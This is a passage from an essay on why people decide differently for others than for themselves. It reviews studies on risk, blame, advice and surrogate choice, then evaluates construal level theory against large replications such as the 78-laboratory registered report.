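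These experiments count against the idea that responsibility automatically makes people cautious. They are weaker evidence about the effect of blame, because the "large" sums in the second experiment reached only £50 and a stranger in an online study has little opportunity to complain. A financial adviser who loses a client's savings, by contrast, has to face the client.

In medicine, fear of blame can explain either choice. A parent who agrees to the flu vaccine and sees her child paralysed has obviously done something, whereas a parent who lets the illness take its course can blame the flu. This reasoning predicts that parents would choose the vaccine less often for a child than for themselves, but in the 2006 study they chose it more often. However, letting someone die can also feel like an act. *Citizen attitudes to non-treatment decision making* describes a Norwegian survey in which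 people were more willing to forgo life-prolonging treatment for themselves than for patients in short stories. One explanation it suggests is that respondents didn't want to be responsible for a death, even an imaginary one. So we can't use fear of blame to predict anything about Ruth until we know which outcome she thinks people would hold against her.

### Advice and the most important reason

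The doctors in Ubel's study were giving advice, and an adviser leaves the final decision and the trouble of carrying it out to someone else. In 1999, Kray and Gonzalez proposed that advisers also weigh options' features differently, concentrating on the most important one, while people choosing for themselves spread their attention over many.

Suppose Ruth is comparing two jobs and has scored each of them out of 10.

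| | Interest | Pay | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Job B | 6 | 7 | 7 |

If she gives interest 40 percent of the weight and the other two features 30 percent each, job A scores 6.0 and job B scores 6.6, so she takes job B. If a friend with the same scores asks for her advice, and she gives interest 70 percent of the weight and the others 15 percent each, job A scores 7.5 and job B scores 6.3, so she recommends job A. Her advice differs from her own choice even though she thinks interest matters most in both cases and agrees with her friend about every score. This account doesn't involve risk, so it is the easiest one to tell apart from the empathy gap.

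Ubel and colleagues gave another 242 doctors a problem that fits this account. Two operations for colon cancer each cure 80 patients in 100 without complications. With the first, 16 patients die and the other 4 are cured but live with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhea. With the second, all 20 die. As Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2006) pointed out about an earlier version in *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?*, the first operation is better for anyone who would rather live with a complication than die. Even so, 37.8 percent of the doctors chose the second operation for themselves, and 24.5 percent recommended it to a patient. According to The Hospitalist's *Physicians Would Choose Different Treatments for Themselves, Patients* (2011), the researchers concluded that doctors weigh the outcomes differently when choosing for themselves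 than when advising a patient. That is plausible, but doctors who were following a norm or feared a lawsuit might have given the same answers.

A related claim depends on the difference between an outcome's desirability (how good it would be) and its feasibility (how easy it would be to bring about). Danziger and his team argue that advisers think about goals, while people choosing for themselves see the obstacles. ISRAEL21c reports that the team also found this difference in real decisions with consequences. Polman and Vohs (2016) cite other work in which people made more idealistic choices and saw fewer trade-offs when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves.

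Such obstacles affect flu vaccination among hospital staff. *The Discrepancy Between Influenza Vaccine Recommendation and Uptake Among Healthcare Workers* surveyed Chinese health workers and found that only 22 percent had the vaccine every year. Among the 90 who had never had it, more than half said they forgot, almost a quarter said it cost too much, and only about one in seven doubted that it worked. Forgetting can keep health workers from getting vaccinated, but it gives them no reason to advise patients against the vaccine. However, this was a survey, not an experiment, and the staff might differ from their patients in other ways.

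Evidence about how people reach decisions gives less support to the idea that they simplify when choosing for others. Mayiwar cites one study in which people looked at more information when choosing options such as jobs for someone else, and another in which they looked at less when choosing between lotteries for someone else. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, participants said they considered more when deciding for their partners than for themselves. One man thought his own case "was simple enough", but for his wife he also considered what his daughters would want.

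It is also unclear whether advice favours caution or risk. *Advice versus choice* (2015), a short review, concludes that advice tends to favour caution unless the adviser has money at stake. Batteux and colleagues mention an experiment in which people did not decide differently for others but did advise them to take less risk with a job. Idealistic advice often favours more risk, since the interesting job is frequently the insecure one. An adviser who puts security first and one who puts interest first both concentrate on a single feature, so the account can't predict their advice without an independent measure of what matters most.

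### Whose wishes the chooser follows

Besides reacting to risks, norms and features of the options, Ruth might be trying to follow the other person's wishes or do what is best for them. These are two of the four perspectives that Tunney and Ziegler describe. In their model, people put more effort into important decisions and aim for the recipient's good, but for trivial decisions they do what they would do for themselves. Choices for others should therefore differ more from choices for oneself when more is at stake.

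Stone and colleagues' experiment shows that predicting a friend's choice is separate from choosing for that friend. They asked another group of students what a similar friend would decide for himself or herself. These students expected the friend to take 32.4 percent of the safety risks and 53.1 percent of the romantic ones, almost exactly what people chose for themselves. Those who decided for a friend took 18.0 and 77.2 percent. Nothing in the predictions suggests that the students who decided for a friend misjudged what the friend wanted, yet they chose differently, even though the friend had asked them to decide.

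A second experiment, with 312 students, showed more clearly that choosing for someone differs from predicting what they would choose. It covered precautions such as wearing a mask during a bird flu outbreak. Students chose more precautions for a friend than for themselves but predicted that the friend would take fewer. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic found the same in doctors, whose decisions for patients did not match their predictions of what the patients would decide.

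Interviews suggest that people mix perspectives when they choose for others. The older adults who imagined making end-of-life decisions weighed their partner's wishes against their partner's good and their own interests. Some of the adults in *Valuing child and adolescent health* put themselves in a child's shoes, and one was sure that any child would rather live in any state of health than die sooner. Others admitted that wanting to keep someone alive could be selfish. A parent deciding about the flu treatment is in a harder position than a husband deciding for his wife. A young child may have no settled view about paralysis for the parent to predict, so the parent has little choice but to decide what is best.

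The evidence that differences grow with the stakes is mixed. Batteux and colleagues report that in medicine the difference disappears when the outcomes are small, as the model implies. In their second experiment with money, a difference appeared only for the larger sums. But people in that experiment took more risk for others than for themselves on gambles that paid no more on average than the sure amount, and it is hard to see how that served the recipient. The findings on relationships contradict the claim, since people take more risk for others than for themselves in minor romantic decisions and about the same risk in major ones. Unless researchers identify a person's perspective before looking at the choice, the model can fit almost any result.

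### When only the actor changes

Suppose Ruth now programs an agent to bargain with her own money. The empathy gap and the surrogate's perspective no longer apply, because she is choosing for herself. She may be calmer while writing the instructions than when an insulting offer arrives, but that difference comes from timing and would arise just as easily if she wrote her answer on paper in advance.

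Blame could still matter, but in a different way. A surrogate takes on responsibility for someone else's outcome, while a person who uses a machine may feel that she has given up some responsibility. Stone and colleagues cite work by Leonhardt, Keller and Pechmann in which people preferred to act indirectly more when choosing for others than for themselves. This suggests that a go-between appeals less when the outcome is one's own, though the appeal may return if the agent can harm the other party to a bargain.

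Social values could apply even when people choose only for themselves. The students who compared themselves with their ideal selves gave two answers that were far apart, even though both described the same person. If writing an instruction leads Ruth to describe how she ought to behave, her agent may be fairer or braver than she is. The experiments on surrogates don't test this, because their participants made particular choices rather than writing rules for themselves.

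Attribute weighting carries over most easily, because it may depend more on the chooser's role than on who receives the outcome. Someone who writes instructions, like an adviser, says what should happen but doesn't do it herself, so she might overlook small difficulties and irritations that would have changed her mind in the moment. But unlike an adviser, Ruth has to live with the result, which may be enough to keep her aware of the obstacles.

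## What construal level theory says

According to construal level theory, people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about distant things in terms of their main features and purposes. If Ruth has promised to help a friend move house next year, she thinks of it as helping a friend, but the day before the move she thinks about boxes, stairs and parking. Advisers may be thinking about a job as something distant when they concentrate on its most interesting feature and forget about the commute.

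The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began with distance in time. *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions* (Liberman and Trope, 1998) compared how people think about the near and the distant future. *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) extended the theory to anything that seems far from the self, the here and the now. Trope and Liberman call this psychological distance and divide it into four kinds.

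| Distance | Near | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The friend moves tomorrow | The friend moves next year |
| Space | She moves to the next street | She moves across the country |
| Social | Ruth's friend moves | A stranger moves |
| Likelihood | She will almost certainly move | She will move only if she gets a job she probably won't get |

All four distances start from the same point, so Trope and Liberman expect people to treat them as versions of one thing. They cite an experiment in which people saw landscape photographs, each with an arrow pointing to somewhere near or far away. Each arrow contained a word such as "tomorrow" or "year", "we" or "others", "sure" or "maybe". People responded faster when the word matched the arrow, for instance when "others" was in an arrow pointing far away. So people seem to associate the four distances with one another, but the experiment doesn't show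 that distance changes how they think.

### Abstract and concrete thinking

A construal is the way a person represents something in her mind. A high-level construal is abstract: it keeps the central features of a thing and drops the rest, so someone who thinks of a mobile phone as a communication device ignores its size. Which features are central depends on her goal. A pickpocket would think of the same phone as a small valuable object, much like a wallet. Abstraction can also add information. Thinking of "playing ball" as "having fun" leaves out the ball, but it makes clear that the game is enjoyable and connects it with other pleasures, such as parties.

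Trope and Liberman give two ways to tell whether a feature is high-level. First, changing a high-level feature changes the thing more. A new speaker changes a lecture more than a new room does, so the speaker is the higher-level feature. Second, the importance of a low-level feature depends on the high-level ones. Ruth cares where a lecture takes place only if the topic interests her, but she cares about the topic wherever the lecture takes place. Without tests like these, researchers could see which feature mattered more at a distance and call it high-level afterwards.

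According to the theory, it makes sense to think about distant things abstractly because their central features change less over distance than their details do. For example, Ruth may want to get in touch with a friend next month. If she plans to send an email and has no internet connection that day, the plan will fail, but she will still want to reach her friend. Abstract ideas also apply to more people. For example, more people use some communication device than use a mobile phone.

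Trope and Liberman go further and claim that people do this out of habit, even when the details are known and fixed. Students may know months ahead which room a lecture will be in and be sure that it won't change. According to the theory, they will still pay less attention to how good the room is than if the lecture were tomorrow. Abstract thinking should, in turn, make things seem further away. In one experiment, people who had just practised looking for large letters made up of small ones judged a dental appointment to be further off than did people who had practised looking for the small letters.

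### Measuring abstraction

*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) separates the theory's two claims. The direct claim is that distance makes people think more abstractly. The downstream claim is that this abstract thinking changes what they predict, prefer and do. If people choose differently for next year without thinking about it more abstractly, something else must explain their choices. A change in choices is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless researchers also measure abstraction.

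Researchers have not always kept to this distinction. Calderon and colleagues reviewed 134 experiments from a meta-analysis of the direct claim and rejected 47 that, in their view, did not test it. Some of these had asked people how much they cared about an outcome's value and how much about its convenience, which is a question about preferences.

The most widely used measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities, each with two descriptions, and people pick the one they prefer. For "locking a door", they can choose "putting a key in the lock", which describes how someone does it, or the more abstract "securing the house", which describes why. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they pick.

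Liberman and Trope used 19 of these activities in the first study of their 1998 paper. They left out six that didn't suit their participants, such as joining the army and climbing a tree. Some of the 32 participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow, and others next year.

The participants also described several activities in their own words, and *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) explains how the researchers sorted these descriptions. A participant might describe reading a science fiction book as "broadening my horizons". The researchers counted that as abstract because the sentence "I broaden my horizons by reading a science fiction book" makes sense. They counted "flipping pages" as concrete because it makes sense only in the reverse order, as in "I read a science fiction book by flipping pages". People who imagined next year gave more abstract answers both on the questionnaire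 and in their own words. The descriptions are useful evidence because nobody had suggested answers to the participants.

Fujita, Henderson and colleagues (2006), in *Spatial Distance and Mental Construal of Social Events*, did the same for distance in space. In their first study, 68 students at a university in New York City imagined that they had moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York, under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. They then chose descriptions for 13 activities they might do there. Students who imagined living near Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions. According to the published article, the students imagined helping a friend move, but Calderon and colleagues obtained the original materials, and the original researchers confirmed that the students had imagined their own move.

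Both results fit the direct claim, although Calderon and colleagues found effects close to zero when they repeated each study with nearly 3,000 people.

The questionnaire also has a flaw, because its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer. Calderon and colleagues asked 300 people to rate each description separately and another 302 to compare the two descriptions of each activity. Both groups rated the abstract ones more positive (*d* = 0.67 and *d* = 0.75). A person who chooses "securing the house" may be thinking about the purpose of a lock, or may simply like that description better. This problem is worst when people describe somebody else's activities, since they may want to be kinder to some people than to others.

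### Attractive but inconvenient

The theory is usually used to predict that distance makes people care more about how desirable an outcome is and less about how feasible it is. This is because desirability concerns why someone would do something, which the theory classes as high-level, while feasibility concerns how they would do it, which is low-level.

Suppose Ruth hears about an interesting lecture at an awkward hour. She scores its interest at +6 and its inconvenience at −5. While the lecture is months away, she gives interest 70 percent of the weight and inconvenience 30 percent. The lecture is then worth

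0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.7

to her, and she signs up. By the evening before, she gives interest only 40 percent of the weight, so the lecture is worth

0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6

and she stays at home. She hasn't learned anything new about the lecture, and the topic appeals to her as much as ever.

Liberman and Trope found a pattern like this in a real choice. Students in Tel Aviv had to complete two assignments for a psychology course, one straight away and one nine weeks later. Each assignment could be on an interesting or a dull topic, with readings in Hebrew, their native language, or in English, which was harder for them. Students gave up interest for ease in the immediate assignment but did the reverse for the later one, even though they would have a week to work on each. They chose both at the same point in the course, so the study did not track whether anyone changed their mind as a deadline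 approached.

According to construal level theory, an option can become more attractive with distance if its main features are better than its details. Trope and Liberman asked people to imagine buying a radio, either the next day or a year later, to listen to morning programmes. When the purchase was a year away, a radio with good sound and a poor built-in clock appealed to them more, and one with poor sound and a good clock appealed to them less. Psychologists and economists often assume that things lose value the longer people have to wait for them, but impatience for immediate rewards can't easily explain these results, because the buyer gets the sound and the clock at the same time.

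The theory also applies to gambles. The prize makes a gamble desirable, and the odds determine how easily someone could win it. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman checked that people treat the odds as less central than the prize. People cared about the prize whatever the odds, but they cared little about the odds when the prize was small. The researchers then asked people to bid on 20 gambles that they would play either the same day or two months later. People bid most for gambles with a good chance of a small prize when they would play that day, but for gambles with a small chance of a large prize when they would play in two months. Distance should therefore make people take more risk, at least when there is a prize to win.

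### Why another person counts as distant

Psychological distance starts from oneself, so everybody else is at some distance. Strangers are further away than friends, and dissimilar people are further away than similar ones. Trope and Liberman point out that people tend to explain their own behaviour by the details of the situation and other people's by general traits. For example, someone who steps on a stranger's toe blames the crowded bus, but if a stranger steps on hers, she thinks he is clumsy.

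If people think about others more abstractly than about themselves, their choices for others should resemble the choices they make for next year, giving more weight to how good an outcome is and less to how convenient it is. *The impact of desirability and feasibility considerations for self and others* reports four studies that support this, both when people predicted others' preferences and when they chose for them. *Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) derives the same prediction for advice.

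Kray's work on advisers fits the theory well. In two of her studies, people focused more on the most important feature when advising a student in another department than when advising one in their own class. Her advisers also felt more responsible than people choosing for themselves and thought of more features that might matter, so caring less doesn't seem to be why they simplified the choice.

The theory predicts choices about risk less well. If distance makes people care more about prizes than odds, they should take more risk for others than for themselves when no loss is possible. The financial studies found at most a slight tendency to do so.

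Construal level theory might explain medical choices better. Trope and Liberman count arguments against an action as lower-level than arguments for it, because side effects matter only if a treatment has some benefit, whereas the benefit matters either way. In several studies they cite, people thought of more arguments for an action and fewer against it when it lay further in the future. This could explain why doctors recommended a flu treatment that they would have refused for themselves, since saving lives is the reason for giving it and paralysis is a side effect.

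But the 2006 study, in which members of the public imagined being in different medical roles, fits this explanation only partly. A parent is much closer to her child than a medical director is to the strangers his guidelines cover. If distance explained the choices, the director would accept treatment most often, followed by the physician, the parent and then the patient. People choosing for others did accept treatment more often than those choosing for themselves, but the roles did not follow that order. Choosing for someone else seems to have mattered more than how distant that person was.

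### Distance and what usually comes with it

Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* says that one reason people think about distant events abstractly is that they usually know less about them. Trope and Liberman agree that the habit probably began this way, but they claim that it continues even when people know as much about a distant event as about a near one. In their experiments, they therefore give everyone the same description of an event and change only its date.

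That makes what people know about the event equal, but not what they know about their own lives. Ruth knows what else she has to do tomorrow, while her diary for next year is empty. In another of the 1998 studies, people planned how many hours they would spend on activities such as study, paid work and television. They planned 67.5 hours for the coming week and 81.5 for a week a year away. Those who planned more academic work for the coming week planned less of everything else, but there was no such trade-off for the distant week. Liberman and Trope concluded that people overlook limits on their time when they plan far ahead. But people may also have been less aware of commitments they hadn't yet made, and the results fit both explanations.

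Uncertainty is harder to separate from distance because the theory treats low likelihood as a kind of distance. Wakslak, Trope and colleagues (2006), in *Seeing the Forest When Entry Is Unlikely*, found that people sorted objects into broader categories when they thought an event was unlikely. Doubting that something will happen is different from not knowing its details. A lecture that will probably be cancelled is distant in the theory's sense even if Ruth knows everything about it, but not knowing the room for a lecture she is sure will take place doesn't make that lecture distant.

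People also tend to associate unlikely things with faraway places. When they heard about a rare blood type in cats, for instance, they expected to find it in cats a long way off. Trope and Liberman take this as support for their idea that all distances are related, but the association also makes experiments harder to interpret. Someone who hears that an event is far away may also think it less likely, and then it isn't clear whether the distance or the lower likelihood changed her thinking.

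Likelihood matters for the strategy method too. A responder who states in advance how she would answer each of 21 possible offers knows that at most one of them will arrive. Because the rest are hypothetical, the theory gives some reason to expect her to think more abstractly than a player who answers an actual offer, even if the game starts within a minute.

A 2008 study by Fujita and colleagues suggests that distance does more than make people care less about things and put less effort into thinking about them. The study used appeals from a wildlife organisation, some about the orcas in Puget Sound and others about a single orca called Simon. When the matter was further in the future, people were less sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments in the appeals about Simon, but more sensitive to it in the appeals about orcas in general. If distance only made people careless,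 they would have been less sensitive in both.

The closest rival explanation is that feelings fade with distance, which resembles the empathy gap explanation of choices for others. On that account, people should care less about anything emotional when it is far off. In construal level theory, the effect depends on whether the emotional feature is central to the person's goal. Trope and Liberman offered people a choice between a film that was funny but not very informative and one that was informative but not funny. Some people wanted to cheer themselves up, and others wanted to learn about a topic. Distance in time made the funny film more attractive to those who wanted to cheer up and the informative film more attractive to those who wanted to learn.

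This is good evidence that distance doesn't always favour cool reasons over feelings. But Trope and Liberman warn that amusement is much milder than hunger, pain or sexual desire, and they accept that strong feelings usually come from concrete details. In most real choices, fading emotion and abstract thinking will therefore have the same effect. Their effects could differ when someone in a bargaining game decides in advance how to respond to an insulting offer. She may be less angry and so more willing to accept, but if she sees the offer mainly as a question of fairness, distance could make her more determined to refuse.

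## Whether distance makes thinking more abstract

Distance can change a responder's mind in this way only if it makes her think more abstractly, and a decade ago the evidence that it does looked strong. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, gathered 267 experiments from 106 papers. They ran one meta-analysis on whether distance makes thinking more abstract and another on the downstream effects on judgement and choice. Both showed a reliable, medium-sized effect.

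Soderberg and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on who ran the experiment, since some of the researchers had ties to the theory's founders. They concluded that it held up across researchers, settings and years. But all these researchers wanted to publish in journals that prefer striking results, so this consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025), a post on a blog that examines the reliability of psychological research, publication bias has made many meta-analyses untrustworthy. One of these meta-analyses, published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1994, even suggested that paranormal phenomena are real. The same journal later published Soderberg and colleagues' work.

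### Correcting for missing results

The typical experiment on the direct claim had only about 70 participants. With 35 people in each group, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If distance had no effect and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, about one experiment in 40 would be published by chance, and the published experiments would have an average *d* of nearly 0.6. A meta-analyst who collected them would report a medium-sized effect.

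Journals are not that strict, and few researchers would run 40 experiments to publish one. But a researcher can analyse the same data in several ways and report the version that worked, which has much the same result.

One way to correct for this is to estimate how many failures went unpublished. Suppose that 80 out of 100 published experiments found a significant effect. If the true effect is large enough that such experiments succeed 80 percent of the time, there may be no unpublished failures. If it is so small that they succeed only 20 percent of the time, researchers must have run 400 experiments to get 80 successes, and published only 20 of the 320 failures.

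The sizes of published effects help distinguish these two explanations. When the true effect is large, many results pass the threshold for significance by a wide margin. When it is small and most failures go unpublished, the published results bunch just above the threshold. The analyst therefore tries many combinations of a true effect and a publication rate for failures to find those that best reproduce the published results.

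Another method uses the funnel plot. If small studies report larger effects than big ones, the analyst fits a line through the points and extends it to an imaginary study so large that chance doesn't affect its result. The line's value there is the corrected effect.

Maier and colleagues applied both ideas to Soderberg and colleagues' data in a 2024 preprint, using robust Bayesian meta-analysis. This technique fits many models, which differ in whether they include a real effect and whether they include publication bias. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predicted the data better. Calderon and colleagues report that this put the direct effect of distance on abstraction near zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results than experiments of this size should have produced.

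Soderberg and colleagues had made their own correction for bias and still found an effect, with a 95 percent interval starting at 0.23. So the same experiments support either a modest effect or almost none, depending on the correction. Sladekova, Webb and Field (2023) point out that each correction method is relatively unbiased only under certain conditions, which include the size of the true effect and the amount of publication bias. Analysts use these methods because they don't know those two things, which makes it hard to choose the right one.

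A near-zero average also doesn't prove that there is no effect. If a model with no effect gets three quarters of the weight and a model with an effect of 0.2 gets the rest, the average is 0.05, which matches neither model's estimate. Replication Index makes this criticism of robust Bayesian meta-analysis and adds that the method's starting assumptions can pull the estimate further towards zero.

*Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), a post on the Replication Index blog, reports an analysis of publications by one of the theory's founders. It found that 74 percent of the tests were significant, compared with the 14 percent expected under the blog's method. Such estimates also depend on assumptions, but several methods now suggest that researchers selectively reported successful results, and reanalysis cannot recover the results they left out.

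### A new test in 78 laboratories

New data can settle more if researchers publish them regardless of the results. Calderon and colleagues' registered report, published in final form in April 2026, combines results from 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions.

The team's rules for choosing which earlier experiments to repeat mostly favoured the theory. The team excluded experiments that others had already failed to replicate, and those whose original results did not fully support the theory. On Liberman's advice, it also left out perceptual measures of abstraction, such as recognising objects in fragmented pictures. It then tested five other measures on a computer by directly telling people to think about events abstractly or concretely. Only the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire about locking doors and similar activities, worked as intended. Telling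 people to think abstractly had a very large effect on their answers (*d* = 1.42), so the questionnaire can detect at least some changes in how people think.

Two of the four protocols repeated the original studies of distance in time and space that used this questionnaire. The team found no suitable originals for social distance and likelihood, so it adapted the same design. In the social protocol, participants pictured someone else doing the activities. In the likelihood protocol, they imagined helping a friend who would move only if he or she got a new job.

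| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Original *d* | New *d* (95% interval) | Change in abstract answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | +0.32 out of 19 |
| Space | Just outside one's own city | Just outside a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | +0.11 out of 13 |
| Social | A person much like oneself | A person unlike oneself | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | −1.39 out of 25 |
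| Likelihood | 95% chance of the job | 5% chance of the job | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | +0.06 out of 9 |

The new result for time is much smaller than the original. To compare them, we can calculate the chance that a random person who imagined next year scores higher than a random person who imagined tomorrow. If scores follow a bell curve, this chance is the share of the curve below *d*/√2, because the gap between two random scores varies √2 times as much as a single score does. The chance is about 74 percent for the original *d* of 0.92 and about 52 percent for the new *d* of 0.08, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

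The original study of time had only 32 participants, so its estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.66. That whole interval is above the new one. For space, the original interval was 0.06 to 1.03, which overlaps slightly with the new one, so a tiny effect would be compatible with both studies.

An experiment needs 4,927 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. None of the earlier experiments that Calderon and colleagues examined had nearly that many, and half could reliably detect only effects of 0.68 or more. Many still reported an effect. Either distance had a much larger effect in those experiments than in the new ones, or chance and selective reporting account for a large part of the earlier findings.

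The results varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce, so the average is unlikely to combine a strong effect in some laboratories with none in others. Country, language and whether people took part online or in a laboratory made no detectable difference either. Each laboratory had only about 37 people in each protocol, so the team could easily have missed small differences, but an effect of 0.92 in a sizeable minority of laboratories would have been hard to miss.

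Even the small effect of time is not very certain. About a fifth of participants in that protocol could not correctly say afterwards when the activities were supposed to take place. Without them, the estimate stays at 0.08, but its interval just includes zero. The effect also appeared in only five of the 19 activities, while five others showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. If distance generally made people think more abstractly, we would expect more consistent results across activities.

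Smaller replications had already given reason to doubt the effect of likelihood. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two experiments by Wakslak and colleagues, with 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34. Neither replication showed that people think more abstractly about unlikely events.

### Nicer descriptions for similar people

The social result is the largest of the four, and it is the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. A British woman of 24, for example, might read about either Hannah, who is 26, has a similar education and shares several of her interests, or Paul, who is 44, has a very different education and shares none of them. According to the theory, she should think about Paul's activities more abstractly. But participants chose an average of 10.60 abstract descriptions for people like Hannah and 9.28 for people like Paul.

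This doesn't show that similarity makes people think more abstractly, because the questionnaire's abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and participants may have been kinder to people like Hannah. A reviewer warned about this before the study began. The team found no sign of the problem in data from an earlier experiment on social distance, but kept a check for it in the analysis.

For the check, a separate group of people had compared the two descriptions of each activity, which gave every activity a score *v* for how much nicer the abstract one sounded. The team then estimated how the odds of choosing the abstract description changed with distance. On a logarithmic scale, the change for a dissimilar person was

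0.01 − 0.34*v*.

When the two descriptions sounded equally pleasant (*v* = 0), social distance made practically no difference. Converted back to the usual scale, its effect was a *d* of 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. When the abstract description was more pleasant by one standard deviation, the change in log odds was −0.33, so the odds of choosing it were about 28 percent lower for someone like Paul than for someone like Hannah.

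For time, the same adjustment supports the theory slightly more, raising the effect from 0.08 to 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19). Both adjusted figures need some caution because the niceness scores ran from −0.05 to 1.51, with most activities well above zero. An estimate for equally pleasant descriptions therefore depends heavily on a few activities at one end of the range. For space and likelihood, adjusting for niceness left the effect at 0.03.

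The social protocol is the closest to self-other decision making, but it compares two kinds of stranger, and no participants described their own activities. The result therefore counts against the idea that people think more abstractly about others who are less like them. The protocol doesn't test whether people think more abstractly about a friend than about themselves, which would have to be true for the theory to explain most self-other differences.

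### The case against the replication

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a 2026 commentary in the same journal, argues that the project fell short of established standards in psychology. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive and some answered in a language other than their own. It also argues that some translations lost the intended meaning of the materials, that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant things sounded, and that the checks on those manipulations did not test what participants had read.

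The commentary also cites positive evidence from recent preregistered studies with large samples. It reports a reanalysis of some of Calderon and colleagues' data and a new replication, and distance in time had an effect in both. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply yet, but some of the objections can be answered from their original data.

Inattention weakens an effect, but not by enough to explain a drop from 0.92 to 0.08. If the 21.5 percent of participants who failed the comprehension question about time had answered at random, an effect of 0.92 would have shrunk to roughly 0.72. More than nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions for it to shrink to 0.08. Excluding those who failed may not remove everyone who was inattentive, however, because people can answer the comprehension question correctly and still not think much about next year.

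Poor translations and second-language speakers should have affected results least in English-speaking countries, which supplied more than a third of the participants. If these problems had hidden a large effect, it should have appeared there. No difference between languages was detected, so the problems are unlikely to have hidden a large effect, though some individual translations may well have been poor.

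The complaint about the manipulation checks is fair. Each participant rated a near or distant description from one of the other protocols instead of the distance they had imagined, for example by saying how distant something taking place tomorrow feels. The differences between near and distant ratings were large, from a *d* of 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood. They confirm that people regard next year as further away than tomorrow, but not that participants had next year in mind while they picked a description of brushing their teeth.

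But the original experiment used nearly the same wording about "tomorrow" and "next year", so if the manipulation was weak, it should have been weak in 1998 too. One difference that might matter is that Liberman and Trope's participants first described seven activities in their own words. The replication dropped this task because reviewers advised against it and because so many written answers would have been impossible to analyse. The original participants may therefore have spent longer imagining the distant future before they reached the questionnaire. Running the experiment with and without the writing task would be an easy way to test this.

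The commentary's new evidence for an effect of distance in time doesn't contradict the registered report, which also found one. The disagreement is about how large the effect is and how easily it appears. Calderon and colleagues themselves cite 2023 work by Nguyen and colleagues, which suggests that a modified version of the questionnaire may show larger and more reliable effects of time. If independent laboratories repeat that finding, the estimate of 0.08 will turn out to be too low. Distance in space, likelihood and social distance would still lack comparable support, and the theory treats all four kinds of distance as versions of the same thing.

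Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, but focuses more on how psychologists should treat a theory after a result like this. It suggests that they consider how the theory is revised as evidence accumulates, instead of declaring that it has passed or failed. That is sensible as long as the revision makes the theory more exact. Calderon and colleagues argue that such an influential theory should specify the conditions under which its effects reliably appear. If the effects require native speakers, unusually attentive participants and a particular warm-up exercise, then distance is a much less basic influence on thought than Trope and Liberman proposed.

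### Twenty studies chosen at random

All four new protocols used the same questionnaire, and a defender could reasonably say that the theory is broader than that. A separate project sampled the literature more widely. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science's conference in Budapest, describes replications of 20 published studies selected at random after a comprehensive search. The replications had 6,513 participants in total, each with 2.5 times as many as the original study, and 19 of the 20 failed.

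The researchers took the multiple of 2.5 from a method that Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015. If someone claims to have seen a planet through a weak telescope and a stronger one shows nothing there, the planet might still exist, but the first observer could hardly have seen it. In the same way, a larger replication can show that an effect, if it exists, is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. The audit's abstract states its conclusion in similar terms.

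The average effect in the audit was a correlation below 0.10, or a *d* below about 0.2, and a rough calculation suggests it may be well below that. If every replication had compared two equal groups totaling about 326 people, a true *d* of 0.2 would have produced a significant result in about nine of the 20 replications (44 percent). A true *d* of 0.08 would have produced about two, and no effect would have produced about one by chance. The real designs differed, so the calculation is only a guide, but the single success fits an effect close to zero much better than one of 0.2.

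The audit is valuable because the researchers chose studies at random rather than targeting the weakest ones. But the conference abstract doesn't include which 20 studies they repeated or how faithfully, so it deserves less weight than the registered report, which has public materials and data. The two projects have different weaknesses, but both found that the published effects are far too large.

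### What is refuted and what is only unsupported

The evidence shows that imagining an activity next year, or in a distant city, does not have a medium or large effect on whether people prefer an abstract description of it. With nearly 3,000 participants in each protocol, the upper ends of the intervals are 0.16 for time and 0.11 for space. It is also no longer reasonable to believe that the effect is strong and general enough to detect with a few dozen students.

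A small effect of time may well be real. The registered report gives it weak support, the adjustment for pleasant wording makes it a little stronger, and the commentary's new study points in the same direction. The large replication and the two smaller ones found no reliable effect of likelihood, so that claim is unsupported, and any effect on this questionnaire is very small. The same goes for the difference between similar and dissimilar strangers.

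Other parts of the theory remain open because the best evidence doesn't cover them. The questionnaire covers the contrast between why and how, but Trope and Liberman also count broader categories and attention to the whole over the parts as abstract thinking. The registered report measured neither as an outcome. The four measures that failed the team's computer tests might work on paper, as their inventors intended. Until somebody runs large, preregistered experiments with measures that work, claims about these kinds of abstraction depend mostly on the small studies that Soderberg and colleagues collected.

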